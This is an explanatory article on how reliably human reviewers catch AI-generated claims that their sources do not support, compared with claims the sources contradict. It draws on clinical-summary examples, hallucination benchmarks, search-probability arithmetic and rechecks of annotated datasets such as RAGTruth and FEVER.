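# How well human reviewers detect AI claims that no source supports

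## What is an unsupported AI output, and what is a reviewer expected to do about it?

An unsupported AI output is a statement by an AI system that its source material does not support. Most such statements come from language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Doctors use these models to summarise consultations, lawyers to draft filings, and office staff to condense reports. The text tends to read equally well whether or not the source documents support it, so hospitals, courts and companies often have a person check it before it is used. How well that person does depends partly on exactly what they are asked to check, and the usual word for the problem, "hallucination", covers several kinds of error.

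### Claims, sources and verdicts

A claim is a single statement in an AI output that someone can check on its own. The source set is the documents or records against which to check it, and the reviewer is the person who does the checking, before or after the output goes into use. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a family doctor writes this note:

> Mrs K., 67, came in on 3 March. Cough for two weeks, no fever. Allergic to penicillin (rash). Takes ramipril 5 mg daily. Chest clear. Plan: stop ramipril, start losartan 50 mg, review in four weeks.

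A language model then turns it into this summary:

> Mrs K. has had a cough for two weeks. She was taking ramipril 5 mg daily. She has no drug allergies. She has never smoked and lives alone. Her next review is due on 31 March.

Those five sentences contain six claims, because the fourth contains two. A claim is *supported* if some passage in the source set states or implies it. The cough and the ramipril dose appear in the note almost word for word. The review date does not, but the note implies it, because four weeks after 3 March is 31 March. A claim is *contradicted* if some passage rules it out, as the penicillin entry rules out "no drug allergies". A claim is *unsupported* if the source set does not state it, imply it or rule it out. The note has nothing about smoking or who Mrs K. lives with, so both claims are unsupported.

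The summary also leaves out the switch to losartan, a defect that none of the three verdicts covers. Clinical researchers call this an omission. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written discharge instructions, defines an omission as the absence of clinically important information that was in the reference text and is needed for safe care. Because an omission leaves no claim to judge, a reviewer who compares each line of the summary with the note can finish without noticing it.

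### Support is not the same as truth

All three verdicts compare a claim with documents. Whether the claim is true of the world is a separate matter. Suppose that Mrs K. has in fact never smoked, that she shares her flat with her sister, and that the doctor mistyped the dose, since her tablets were 2.5 mg. Four of the claims then fall into four different cells:

| | True of Mrs K. | False of Mrs K. |
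|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the note** | She has had a cough for two weeks. | She was taking ramipril 5 mg daily. |
| **Unsupported by the note** | She has never smoked. | She lives alone. |

A reviewer with only the note to hand would pass the wrong dose, and would be right to, if the task is to check the summary against the note. The same reviewer should flag "never smoked", although it happens to be true. (Contradicted claims can be true as well. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, give the example of a model that reads a text dating Google's founding to 2001 and answers 1998, which is the right year and the wrong answer for that text.)

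Models can produce many claims that are true but unsupported. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared a name with one of 995 well-known public figures. They asked three commercial models to label each person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender from the text alone, with "cannot determine" as an option. When the text gave details that conflicted with the celebrity's, no model ever gave the celebrity's details instead. But when the text gave none of these details and said only, for instance, that the person had joined a choir, one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it gave the same label to a person with a made-up name. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country.

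Of these labels, 98.6% were correct about the celebrity, but the person in the text was someone else with the same name, and nothing in the text supported any of the labels. A reviewer who checked them by looking up the celebrity would have passed nearly all of them. The experiment tested only models, not human reviewers, but it shows the difference between whether a claim is correct and whether the document supports it, which a hurried reviewer can easily confuse.

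Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported claim should count as a fault, mostly because they have different tasks in mind. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formalize the disagreement in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They write R ⊨ c if the reference material R gives sufficient evidence for a claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c if R contradicts c. A claim is unsupported if neither holds. A *faithfulness* standard faults an answer if it contains any claim for which R ⊨ c does not hold. A *factual correctness* standard faults it only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific factual statement that is false.

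The two standards give the same result for a plain correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks. Valjakka and colleagues studied general-knowledge questions with short reference answers, where it makes little sense to penalize a true extra detail. They accept that faithfulness is often the right standard for summaries and other work based on given documents. That seems right for Mrs K., because the next doctor will read "never smoked" and assume that a colleague asked her and wrote down the answer, when nobody did.

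### Where the support can be missing

Mrs K.'s summary is an easy case in one respect, because its source set is a single short note. In the *closed setting*, a reviewer checks claims against a fixed, known source set, which may be one note or one patient's whole record. In the *open setting*, the source set isn't fixed, and the reviewer checks against everything published. A reviewer who has read the whole note can say that it doesn't mention smoking, but one who has searched the medical literature for an hour can say only that the search found nothing.

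Outputs in the open setting often include citations, or should, and the support can be missing in three ways. Suppose the model also drafts a letter to Mrs K. with the sentence "Ramipril causes a cough in about one patient in ten."

- **No source is given.** The sentence stands alone, and the reviewer has to go and look for support. A bare claim may have plenty of it; the letter just gives no hint where.
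- **The cited source does not exist.** The sentence carries a journal reference with plausible names, a year and page numbers, and no such article ever appeared. A search in a library catalogue or a database will usually expose this, with no need to understand any pharmacology.
- **A real source lacks the content that the citation credits to it.** The article exists and concerns ramipril, but it reports on blood pressure and has nothing about coughs. To find this out the reviewer has to open the article and read it. If the article turns out to give a very different figure for coughs, the verdict changes from unsupported to contradicted, at least relative to that article.

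The sentence about coughs could be true in every one of these cases, and some other document could support it. The reviewer has found a fault in the citation, which justifies suspicion but doesn't show that the claim is false. Reviewers are probably more tempted to make the opposite mistake of confirming that the article exists without checking whether it supports the claim.

### The vocabulary in the research

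Studies of these faults rarely use "unsupported" and "contradicted" exactly as set out above. An influential early pair of terms comes from Maynez and colleagues' 2020 study of machine-written news summaries, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. An *intrinsic* hallucination misstates what is in the source, and an *extrinsic* one adds something the source does not contain. Valjakka and colleagues treat a contradiction of the reference as the standard case of intrinsic hallucination, and an addition that the reference neither supports nor contradicts as extrinsic. Intrinsic therefore roughly corresponds to contradicted, and extrinsic to unsupported.

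The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are only a rough guide, because their meanings have changed. Hajji and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output with no grounding in the model's training data, and "intrinsic" for output that contradicts *or oversteps* the text in front of the model. Under their definitions, "she has never smoked" is an intrinsic hallucination, while the older scheme would call it extrinsic. A rate of "intrinsic hallucinations" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

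*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, by Rashkin and colleagues, tests whether a statement is *attributable to identified sources* by asking whether an ordinary reader would agree with it if it began "according to this source". Passing the test corresponds closely to being supported, but the test doesn't distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones, since both fail.

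The test dataset RAGTruth separates contradicted claims from unsupported ones. It is named after retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents and a language model writes its answer from them. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 responses from six models and hired annotators to mark every faulty stretch of text. The annotators labeled contradicted text *conflict* and unsupported text *baseless information*, and graded each as evident or subtle. In one evident conflict, a model recommended 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best 3D ultrasound pictures, but the source passage gave 24 to 30 weeks. Subtle baseless information includes inferred details and sentiments that go slightly beyond the documents.

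Niu and colleagues counted a claim as baseless even if it might be true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards when its data sheet doesn't mention them. They did this because models make a fair number of mistakes when they supply detailed facts from memory, partly because the memory is out of date. But they also tagged these passages separately so that other researchers could exclude them. If the field for outdoor seating was blank and a model wrote that the restaurant had none, the annotators also marked the sentence as baseless, since a blank field isn't evidence either way.

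Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions. Overall, 43.1% of responses contained at least one fault, but the models are from 2023, so that rate is out of date. The imbalance matters more to reviewers than the overall rate, because someone who is good at spotting contradictions may still miss baseless information.

### What reviewers do, and how to score them

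An organisation can ask a reviewer to do three different things. The first is to check each output before it is used. For example, the doctor reads the summary of Mrs K.'s visit against the note and corrects it before it enters her record. The second is to audit samples afterwards, as when a hospital's quality team compares fifty of last month's summaries with the notes. The third is to monitor the system as a whole by following complaints, correction rates and odd patterns, with the authority to have it changed or switched off. All three can be part of human oversight, which means people monitoring, correcting, overriding or stopping an AI system. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

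Of the three, only the check before use can keep a given false allergy entry out of a patient's record. It also takes the most work and is the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. An audit comes too late for the patients in the sample, but it can show how common faults are if the auditors recognise them. Monitoring covers the most outputs but examines each claim least closely. If nobody notices that "never smoked" has no source, nobody complains, and monitoring does not detect it.

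A reviewer's *hit rate* is the share of faulty claims they flag, and their *false alarm rate* is the share of sound claims they flag. Both are needed to judge performance, since a reviewer who flags every claim has a perfect hit rate. *Prevalence* is the share of all claims that are faulty, which depends on the material under review, not the reviewer.

A reviewer with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5% who checks 1,000 claims, 2% of them faulty, will catch 14 of the 20 faulty claims and miss 6. The reviewer will also wrongly flag 49 of the 980 sound claims, so only 14 of the 63 flags, or 22%, will be right. If the prevalence of faulty claims rises to 20% and the reviewer's rates stay the same, the reviewer will catch 140 of 200 faulty claims and wrongly flag 40 of 800 sound ones, so 78% of the flags will be right. In general, the number of faulty claims that get through is N ×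 p × (1 − h), where N is the number of claims, p is the prevalence and h is the hit rate.

Measured detection rates depend on what a study counts as "faulty". If an experimenter plants wrong numbers in a summary and counts how many of them people find, the result is a hit rate for claims the source contradicts. That rate may be a poor guide to how often people catch claims the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as "lives alone".

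### How common the faults are

For clinical notes, the best-known figures come from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025). Clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences of model-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them, or about 191 sentences. The omission rate was 3.45%. The hallucination figure is a per-sentence prevalence in the closed setting. It includes both invented content and content that negates what came up in the consultation, so it is not a rate of unsupported claims alone. At the 1.47% rate, notes of thirty sentences would have nearly one hallucinated sentence for every two notes.

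Other models have done far worse on other clinical tasks. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23–25% for four models that summarised reports on thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from an artery in the brain. These rates also include both unsupported claims and contradictions of the source. For example, one model described artery segments that the report never mentioned, and a summary called a successful procedure unsuccessful.

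The most current figures measure something else again: how often models guess when they do not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), put the rate in November at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. The lowest rates listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the test itself, are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The test consists of factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering, and the firm calculates the rate as

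incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate leaves out correct answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 40, a model with a 59% rate answers about 24 wrongly, while one with an 11% rate answers about 4 wrongly and mostly declines to answer the rest. A 59% rate therefore does not mean that 59% of what the model writes is false. The test compares answers with known correct ones rather than with a set of sources, so it measures false claims, not unsupported ones. It is still indirectly relevant to unsupported claims, because a model that readily fills gaps in its knowledge may well do the same with gaps in a patient's record, though the test does not show that.

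The reported hallucination rate for a single model, GPT-6 Astra, varies widely with the choice of measure. In September, Artificial Analysis gave it a rate of 51% on an earlier version of the test, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that OpenAI's launch post first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, then 2% later that afternoon. A rate that leaves correct answers out of the denominator is always higher than the share of wrong answers among all answers to the same questions, and much higher for a model that answers most questions correctly.

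## Why is missing support harder to establish than a contradiction?

Mrs K.'s summary contained one contradicted claim, "no drug allergies", and two unsupported ones, that she has never smoked and that she lives alone. A reviewer with only a short note to check against can settle all three in about a minute. This would be harder if the reviewer had to check the same summary against Mrs K.'s whole 60-page record.

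### One passage, or all sixty pages

The reviewer needs only one passage, the penicillin entry, to show that "no drug allergies" is wrong, and can stop reading once they find it. If the record has a single entry, equally likely to be on any page, a reviewer who reads in order will reach it after (60 + 1)/2 = 30.5 pages on average. If three pages mention the allergy, the average falls to about 15. To show that nothing in the record supports "lives alone", the reviewer has to read all 60 pages, because a district nurse may have written it on the last one.

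A reviewer can stop searching after finding one passage that supports or contradicts a claim. But the reviewer can call a claim unsupported only after checking the whole record, and can't tell in advance which claims will require this.

Few people read a record from page 1. They search for "smok" and, if it appears, find it in seconds instead of reading 30 pages. When the search finds nothing, they still have to look for entries such as "20 a day until 2009" and "tobacco: nil", which describe smoking history without containing the search term. Search tools therefore speed up finding a passage much more than they speed up ruling one out.

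Support is also harder to rule out when it is implied by several passages rather than stated in one. The review date in Mrs K.'s summary followed from two entries together, and such cases are not rare. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) presents 185,445 short claims that annotators checked against the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. In 16.82% of cases, the verdict depended on more than one sentence in combination. To prove strictly that support is missing, a reviewer would have to rule out combinations too, and 60 pages make 1,770 pairs of pages. In practice nobody checks pairs, so the reviewer has to remember page 12 when reading page 47.

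One passage may not be enough to prove a contradiction either, because a later record can correct it. If an allergy clinic tested Mrs K. last year and took penicillin off her allergy list, the old entry no longer disproves the claim. A careful reviewer would look for a later correction, but they would at least know what to look for.

### What a failed search is worth

Reading all 60 pages proves absence only if the reader overlooks nothing. Suppose that 5% of claims are unsupported and the other 95% supported, and that a search overlooks existing support 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 claims, the search comes up empty for all 50 unsupported ones, and also for 95 of the 950 supported ones. So when a search fails, the probability that the claim is really unsupported is

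0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 34%.

A reviewer who flagged every claim after a failed search would be wrong about two times in three. In general the probability is p / (p + (1 − p)m), where p is the share of claims that are unsupported and m is the share of existing support that the search overlooks. It varies a lot with both:

| Share of claims unsupported | Search overlooks 25% | Search overlooks 10% | Search overlooks 1% |
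|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 50% | 71% | 96% |

The first row is discouraging because it shows that as models improve and unsupported claims become rarer, a failed search becomes weaker evidence that a claim is unsupported, unless the searching improves too. A second reviewer helps if the two overlook different things. If each misses 10% of supporting passages independently, both miss only 1%, which raises the probability that the claim is unsupported from 34% to 84%. But an oddly worded passage that one reviewer skips is probably easy for the other to skip too, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

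The FEVER project measured how much people overlook in a search of this kind. Its annotators could look at any Wikipedia page but were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. For 1% of the data, Thorne and colleagues then had expert annotators search for all possible evidence sentences, with no suggested time limit. Of the evidence that the ordinary annotators had marked, 95.42% was right, but they had marked only 72.36% of what the experts found. The second figure counts sentences, not claims, and an annotator can miss many sentences without getting the claim wrong. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them film listings, but an annotator who found only one would still reach the right verdict. The 28% shortfall is therefore not the m in the formula, which counts only searches that miss all the available support.

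*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence on the verdicts themselves. It describes a competition for claim-checking software on the same data. Afterwards, volunteers and organizers reviewed evidence that the programs had found and the annotators had not. Across 618 claims, the new evidence overturned 87 verdicts of "not enough information" and only 3 of "supported" or "refuted". The organizers had favoured claims for review that many programs got wrong, so 87 in 618 is not an error rate for the whole collection, and the mix of verdicts among the 618 may explain part of the difference between 87 and 3.

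Still, the search argument predicts this lopsided result. The volunteers also found 308 further sets of evidence for claims already labeled supported or refuted, and almost none of them changed a verdict. Another passage rarely changes a verdict that already rests on one, but it can overturn a verdict that no evidence exists. Of the 87 overturned verdicts, 44 became "supported" and 43 "refuted", so a failed search can miss a contradiction as well as support.

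A finding that no source supports a claim is also hard for someone else to check. A colleague can check a reported contradiction by reading the passage, but has to repeat the search to check that support is missing. The FEVER annotators recorded the sentences behind each "supported" or "refuted" label, but had nothing to record for "not enough information". To train its own program, the team had to create material for that class by pairing claims with sentences from a similar page or a random one.

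### Searching without a last page

A reviewer can finish reading a 60-page record, but in the open setting there is always more to search, so the reviewer stops when time or patience runs out. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, had annotators look for errors in computer-written basketball reports and told them to consult no more than four earlier games. Checking a player's average for the season so far takes all the earlier games, so the annotators had to mark such claims "not checkable". The limit was a sensible way to keep the job manageable, but the same label also covered statements that nobody could ever check, such as what a player was worried about, and a reader of the results can't tell the two apart.

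Checking against more sources does not remove the difficulty. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, scored the reasoning that models wrote when answering medical exam questions. An automated judge compared each claim with the question and an expert's explanation. If those did not settle the claim, the judge checked the 20 best matches from a library of 346,691 medical passages. A claim counted as a contradiction if any reference refuted it and as a fabrication if no reference could settle it. For GPT-5.4-mini working alone, an average of 4.2% of claims were contradictions and 11.0% were fabrications.

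Jang and colleagues call the fabrication rate an upper bound and less reliable than the contradiction rate, because it depends on how much the reference library covers. An invented "roughly 12% of such presentations" would get the same label as a correct 12% from a journal outside the library. Adding books to the library would not make a refuted claim true, provided that the refuting passage is right.

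The formula above shows why searching longer does not solve this problem. Suppose the reviewer can't reach a tenth of the existing support because it is behind paywalls or in languages they don't read. Then m never falls below 10%. If 5% of claims are unsupported, failing to find support can't raise the probability that a claim is unsupported above 34%, however long the reviewer searches.

### Nothing to clash with

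Absence is slow to prove because searching takes time, but a reviewer must suspect a claim before they search for its source. Someone who has just read the penicillin entry is likely to suspect an error when they see "no drug allergies". "She has never smoked" doesn't raise suspicion, because the reader remembers nothing that contradicts it. To catch it, they have to ask where the claim came from, and do the same for every other sentence that sounds fine.

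Researchers often assume that missing support is harder to establish than a contradiction. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes contradictions as often easier to detect and additions as often needing outside knowledge, but offers no measurements. In its example of an addition, a summary of an article about Paris claims that the city has Europe's largest rainforest. Most readers would notice that at once, which suggests that plausible additions are the difficult ones. Readers also need outside knowledge only to decide whether an addition is true, not whether the article supports it.

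Research on perception gives this idea some support. According to *Stage 2 Registered Report*, a study of asymmetries in visual perception, the senses can signal that something is present but not that it is absent, so people have to infer absence from the belief that they would have noticed the thing if it were there. They respond more slowly to the absence of a faint stimulus than to its presence, and have trouble forming associations with absence. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* extends the argument to visual search and long-term memory, where accurate beliefs about their own abilities can help people judge absence faster and more accurately.

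A reviewer who says "The record doesn't mention smoking" is assuming they would have noticed if it did. That assumption is a guess about m, the probability of overlooking support that exists. Suppose 5% of claims are unsupported, and a reviewer searches for support for one claim and finds none. If the reviewer believes m is 1%, they will be 84% sure the claim is unsupported. If m is actually 10%, they should be only 34% sure.

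In a related finding, called the *feature-positive effect*, animals learn a rule more quickly when the signal is the presence of a feature than when it is the absence of one. *Mechanisms of object recognition*, which reviews research on pigeons, explains the effect through learning from errors. When a feature marks the rewarded pictures, the same element recurs, so the bird's response to it builds up quickly. When the feature's absence is the signal, the bird must first learn to respond to each background separately. The parallel with reading is loose, since a pigeon learning over many trials is doing a different task from a doctor reading a discharge summary. But unsupported claims, like the pictures without the feature, have no common mark that a reviewer could learn to look for.

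Users' accounts of their own experience also fit, though they can't prove much. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey in which 68% of participants had personally encountered hallucinations, a term that here covered errors of all kinds. Of those, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign, and one wrote that the answers "contradicted common sense". People can describe only the errors they noticed, so such a survey will always favour errors that contradict something. One participant who was unsure wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

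Readers can also fill the gap from their own knowledge. *When the Text Is Silent*, a study of people who share a celebrity's name, shows this most clearly, though in models. One of its texts described Sheryl Crow only as liking long walks and keeping a small vegetable garden. GPT-5.6 Luna labeled her occupation as entertainment because she "is identified as an entertainer", although the text did not identify her as one. The effect on occupation labels was 30.7 percentage points for celebrities with lasting fame and 7.3 for those who had drawn attention for a single month. The effect disappeared when Wang and Song replaced the name with a placeholder. The other two models never filled in an occupation, age or country from memory.

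Adding a warning that annotators with low accuracy would be removed raised the rate of remembered occupations by 8.7 points, and promising a bonus for specific answers raised it by 12.4. The warning's effect is more surprising, since it was meant to encourage accuracy but made the labels less faithful to the text, presumably because the remembered facts were accurate. Wang and Song argue, but did not test, that human coders who recognise a name may make the same assumption unless strict rules prevent it. If they are right, a reviewer told to "make sure the summary is accurate" may pass a claim simply because they know it is true.

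### Easy absences and hard contradictions

Establishing that support is missing takes a long search only when the support could be anywhere in the sources. An invented journal reference takes one lookup, because it gives the volume and page where the article should be. If the reviewer finds a different article there, or none, no further search is needed. Similarly, if a record has a box for smoking status, the box is blank and the notes are short, the reviewer can reject "never smoked" almost as quickly as "no drug allergies".

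Contradictions can also be hard to see, even when the reader is looking at the right passage. The RAGTruth collection, which separates conflicts with the source from baseless additions, includes a case where the source article reported that a pharmacists' association *opposed* laws that require or prohibit its members' participation in executions. The model wrote that the association had *urged* laws prohibiting it. Nearly all the other words match, so a reader who checks only that the source mentions the same topic, association and laws could easily miss the contradiction.

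Other contradictions can't be found by comparing a claim with a single passage in the source. An example report in Thomson and Reiter's basketball study had one team ahead 59–42 at half-time, when it was behind 46–52. The report-writing systems' data gave points by quarter, so a reader with those data would have to add two numbers for each team to notice the error. A real report in the same study described a team as "out-scoring" its opponents 28–28. A reader who pays attention to what the words mean can spot that error without a source, but all the competing programs missed it.

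### What automated checkers find

Software often detects missing support more easily than contradictions, so the difficulty is not common to every kind of checker. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) describes a detector that hides each word of an output in turn, tries to recover it from the source text, and flags the word if nothing in the source matches well enough. On RAGTruth's question answers and news summaries, it caught 75.8% of evident baseless text and 82.9% of subtle baseless text, but only 15.8% of evident conflicts and 18.3% of subtle ones.

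The reason is nearly the reverse of the missing-cue account. A program that measures resemblance can easily pick out baseless text because it resembles nothing in the source. A conflict shares most of its words with the passage it contradicts, so the program scores it as a good match. "Urged" scored 0.787 on the detector's confidence scale, well above the 0.68 threshold for flagging a word, so it was not flagged. The program also routinely compares every word with the whole source, an exhaustive search that tires human readers.

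A failed search doesn't prove that support is missing. Only 41% of the text flagged in the question answers, and 43% in the summaries, was actually faulty.

Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, used a different signal, the pattern of *attention*, which is how strongly a language model draws on each earlier word as it processes a text. Their detector also found far more baseless text than conflicts in answers and summaries, but it found more conflicts than baseless text in descriptions of local businesses written from structured data sheets. An ordinary language model trained for the same job did not show this reversal on those descriptions, so which fault is detected more often depends on the method as well as the task. The table gives the share of evident faults that each detector caught.

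| Detector | Task | Baseless text | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada and Arase | Question answering | 87.6% | 14.0% |
| Yamada and Arase | News summaries | 50.1% | 16.6% |
| Ogasa and Arase, attention | Question answering | 74.4% | 4.0% |
| Ogasa and Arase, attention | News summaries | 46.5% | 16.4% |
| Ogasa and Arase, attention | Business descriptions | 50.5% | 64.7% |
| Ogasa and Arase, trained language model | Business descriptions | 51.6% | 43.7% |

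The two studies count slightly different units, characters in one and word fragments in the other, so comparisons between them are rough. Ogasa and Arase's attention detector caught only 7–9% of subtle conflicts, but its test texts contained very few of them. All of these detectors are small research systems, and a leading model that reads both texts and reasons about them might find a different order of difficulty. The results do show that unsupported text is not inherently harder to detect. The difficulty depends on how the checker works, and people check by reading a limited amount and noticing what seems out of place.

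### Comparing people on the two kinds of error

Researchers could test whether missing support is harder to detect than a contradiction by giving reviewers a document and a summary with equal numbers of contradicted claims and plausible unsupported ones, then comparing how often reviewers catch each kind. A limited search found no experiment that does this.

The closest evidence comes from an entry in Thomson and Reiter's basketball competition. A team from Laval University used software to highlight suspect words, and one person then marked the errors. The person found 92.0% of the wrong names and 86.2% of the wrong numbers, but only 23.7% of the "not checkable" statements. The software alone had caught 50.0% of those statements, so the person seems to have dismissed many correct warnings. This is understandable because only 19% of the software's warnings of this type were right.

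The gap between 92% and 24% doesn't measure how much harder it is to establish missing support than a contradiction. "Not checkable" includes claims that would take too long to check. The scoring also followed Thomson and Reiter's *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), which counts errors about the real world, not departures from the data. For instance, the systems had no information about a team's next game, so they guessed the opponent and the day. Correct guesses didn't count as errors. The guesses were usually wrong, though, and annotators could look up the fixture and mark a wrong name. So some of the "wrong names" that people caught so well were unsupported by the data the system had, and they were easy to catch because a fixture list is quick to check.

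"Not checkable" errors are also rare. In the 2020 study, they made up 6 of 418 errors. All three annotators agreed on only one of the six, compared with 124 of 184 wrong numbers. This lower agreement is consistent with the search argument, but six cases are weak evidence.

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, showed 27 people an image for six seconds, then a sentence about it one word at a time, and asked whether the two matched. Participants recognised 90.88% of errors about how things were related, 89.30% of errors about which things were there, and 86.18% of errors about their properties, with no significant difference between the three. These types of error do not correspond to the distinction between unsupported and contradicted claims. A viewer who has seen the whole of a picture with no dog in it can treat "a dog" as contradicted,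 but a record that doesn't mention a dog does not establish whether there was one.

The same experiment recorded brain activity. Within about a fifth of a second, errors that participants caught drew stronger responses than errors they missed. This is consistent with missed errors giving no early cue, but it doesn't show why the cue was absent, and inattention might produce the same recording.

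## How many faulty claims do reviewers miss in controlled tests?

To count the faults that reviewers miss, researchers need to know where the faults are. They can give reviewers texts with known faults, or have other people more thoroughly recheck texts that have already been checked. Most of the evidence on people who review with the source in front of them comes from rechecking, because large annotated collections already existed. However, the people who recheck can also be wrong.

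### A second look at RAGTruth

The annotators who marked faults in the RAGTruth collection worked under conditions that few hospital or office reviewers have. Niu and colleagues hired people with degrees in English, communications or a related field and paid them $25 an hour. Each page showed one source and six models' responses to it. The sources averaged 381 words, and the annotators' only job was to find and classify faults. Two annotators marked each response independently. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and on 78.8% of *spans*, the individual stretches of text they marked, and a third review followed when they differed considerably.

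A later recheck found many more faults than those figures suggest. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge 2,675 of the responses. The model's output differed from the original annotation in 1,546 cases, or 58%. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed each of those cases independently and settled their differences by discussion. They found 1.68 times as many faulty responses as the original annotators had, and 3.1 times as many faulty spans. They also found at least one fault in 676 responses where the original annotators had marked none.

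If the new labels are right, the original annotators caught at most 60% (1/1.68) of the faulty responses and at most 32% (1/3.1) of the faulty spans. In RAGTruth++, a smaller recheck published by Blue Guardrails in 2025, two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the responses, and the number of marked spans rose even more sharply, from 86 to 865. The figure for whole responses is more reliable than the span counts, which depend on how finely annotators divide a text, since one bad sentence can count as one span or three.

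Some of the missed faults are clear errors. One source reported that an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response gave the figures as "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another response changed a plaintiff's name from Joe Doe to John Doe. Other faults are debatable. One article described Turkey only as the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and the response called it "a common route" for people joining a terrorist group there. An annotator could reasonably read that as a paraphrase, but Niu and colleagues' definitions already counted inferred details as baseless, so Yu and colleagues don't seem to have introduced a stricter rule.

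Yu and colleagues also sorted the 3,540 spans they added by type. Unsupported generalizations, such as the one about Turkey, made up 38.6%, inferences stated as fact 17.5%, numerical and logical inconsistencies 25.4%, and details from the model's own memory 8.1%. The generalizations and inferences together come to 56%, and most of them are presumably unsupported claims. But at least one "inference stated as fact" contradicts the article instead. The response said that a fraternity could hardly sue *Rolling Stone* because it was not a public figure, which reverses the article's reasoning.

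The original annotators agreed with each other surprisingly often. The 676 additions and the ratio of 1.68 imply roughly 1,000 faulty responses before the recheck and 1,670 after it, or about 60% of all responses. If each annotator had independently missed 40% of the faulty responses, they would have disagreed on 48% of them (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 29% of all responses. Across the whole collection, they disagreed on 8.2%. So either the two annotators mostly overlooked the same faults, or both read the instructions more leniently than Yu and colleagues did. In both cases, the second annotator added much less than an independent second reader should have.

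The recheck could also miss faults, because Yu and colleagues inspected only a random 70 of the 1,129 responses where the language model agreed with the original annotation. They put the accuracy there above 98%, so at most one of the 70 was wrong, but a fault that both the model and the original annotators overlooked would usually have stayed unmarked. On the other hand, the two authors knew that a model had disagreed with every label they were rechecking, which may have made them readier to change it.

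The faults that the annotators missed also affect the scores of automated checkers, because under the original labels, a checker that flags one is counted as raising a false alarm. Yamada and Arase's detector, for instance, probably raised fewer false alarms than its RAGTruth scores suggest.

### When models dispute the labels

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar recheck on two older collections of machine-written news summaries, QAGS-C with 235 summaries and SummEval with 1,600. Three experts had judged each summary. In QAGS-C their majority vote decided each sentence, while in SummEval a summary counted as faulty if any of the three gave it less than full marks for consistency. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged every summary, gave a reason, and quoted any words they found faulty. When the two models and the human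 label did not all agree, two of the paper's authors decided the case.

The adjudicators reviewed all 41 such disputes in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. When both models opposed the human label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 71% of cases in QAGS-C (15 of 21) and 87% in SummEval (55 of 63). When only GPT-5 Mini opposed the label, they agreed with it less often, in 1 of 12 cases in QAGS-C and 3 of 10 in SummEval. When only Gemini did, they agreed with it in 6 of 8 and 20 of 27.

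Converting the published percentages back into counts gives an approximate hit rate for the original experts. In QAGS-C, the adjudicators found 16 faulty summaries that the experts had passed and cleared 6 that the experts had flagged. The experts had therefore caught 116 of 132 faulty summaries, a hit rate of 88%, and wrongly flagged 6 of the 103 summaries without faults, or about 6%. In SummEval, the 100 reviewed disputes contained 56 missed faults and 22 false alarms. The experts missed 17% of the faulty summaries if they were right in all 142 unreviewed disputes, and about 36% if those disputes would have gone the same way as the reviewed ones.

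These miss rates are mostly well below the 40% for RAGTruth. Three experts should do better than two annotators, and the summaries were only about 50 to 60 words long. But the adjudication behind the figures was weaker. Before deciding, the adjudicators saw the original label and both models' reasons and quotations. They were computer scientists without special preparation, and they applied their own ideas of what a hallucination is. If they still disagreed after discussion, the label was decided by a majority of five votes, two of which came from the models.

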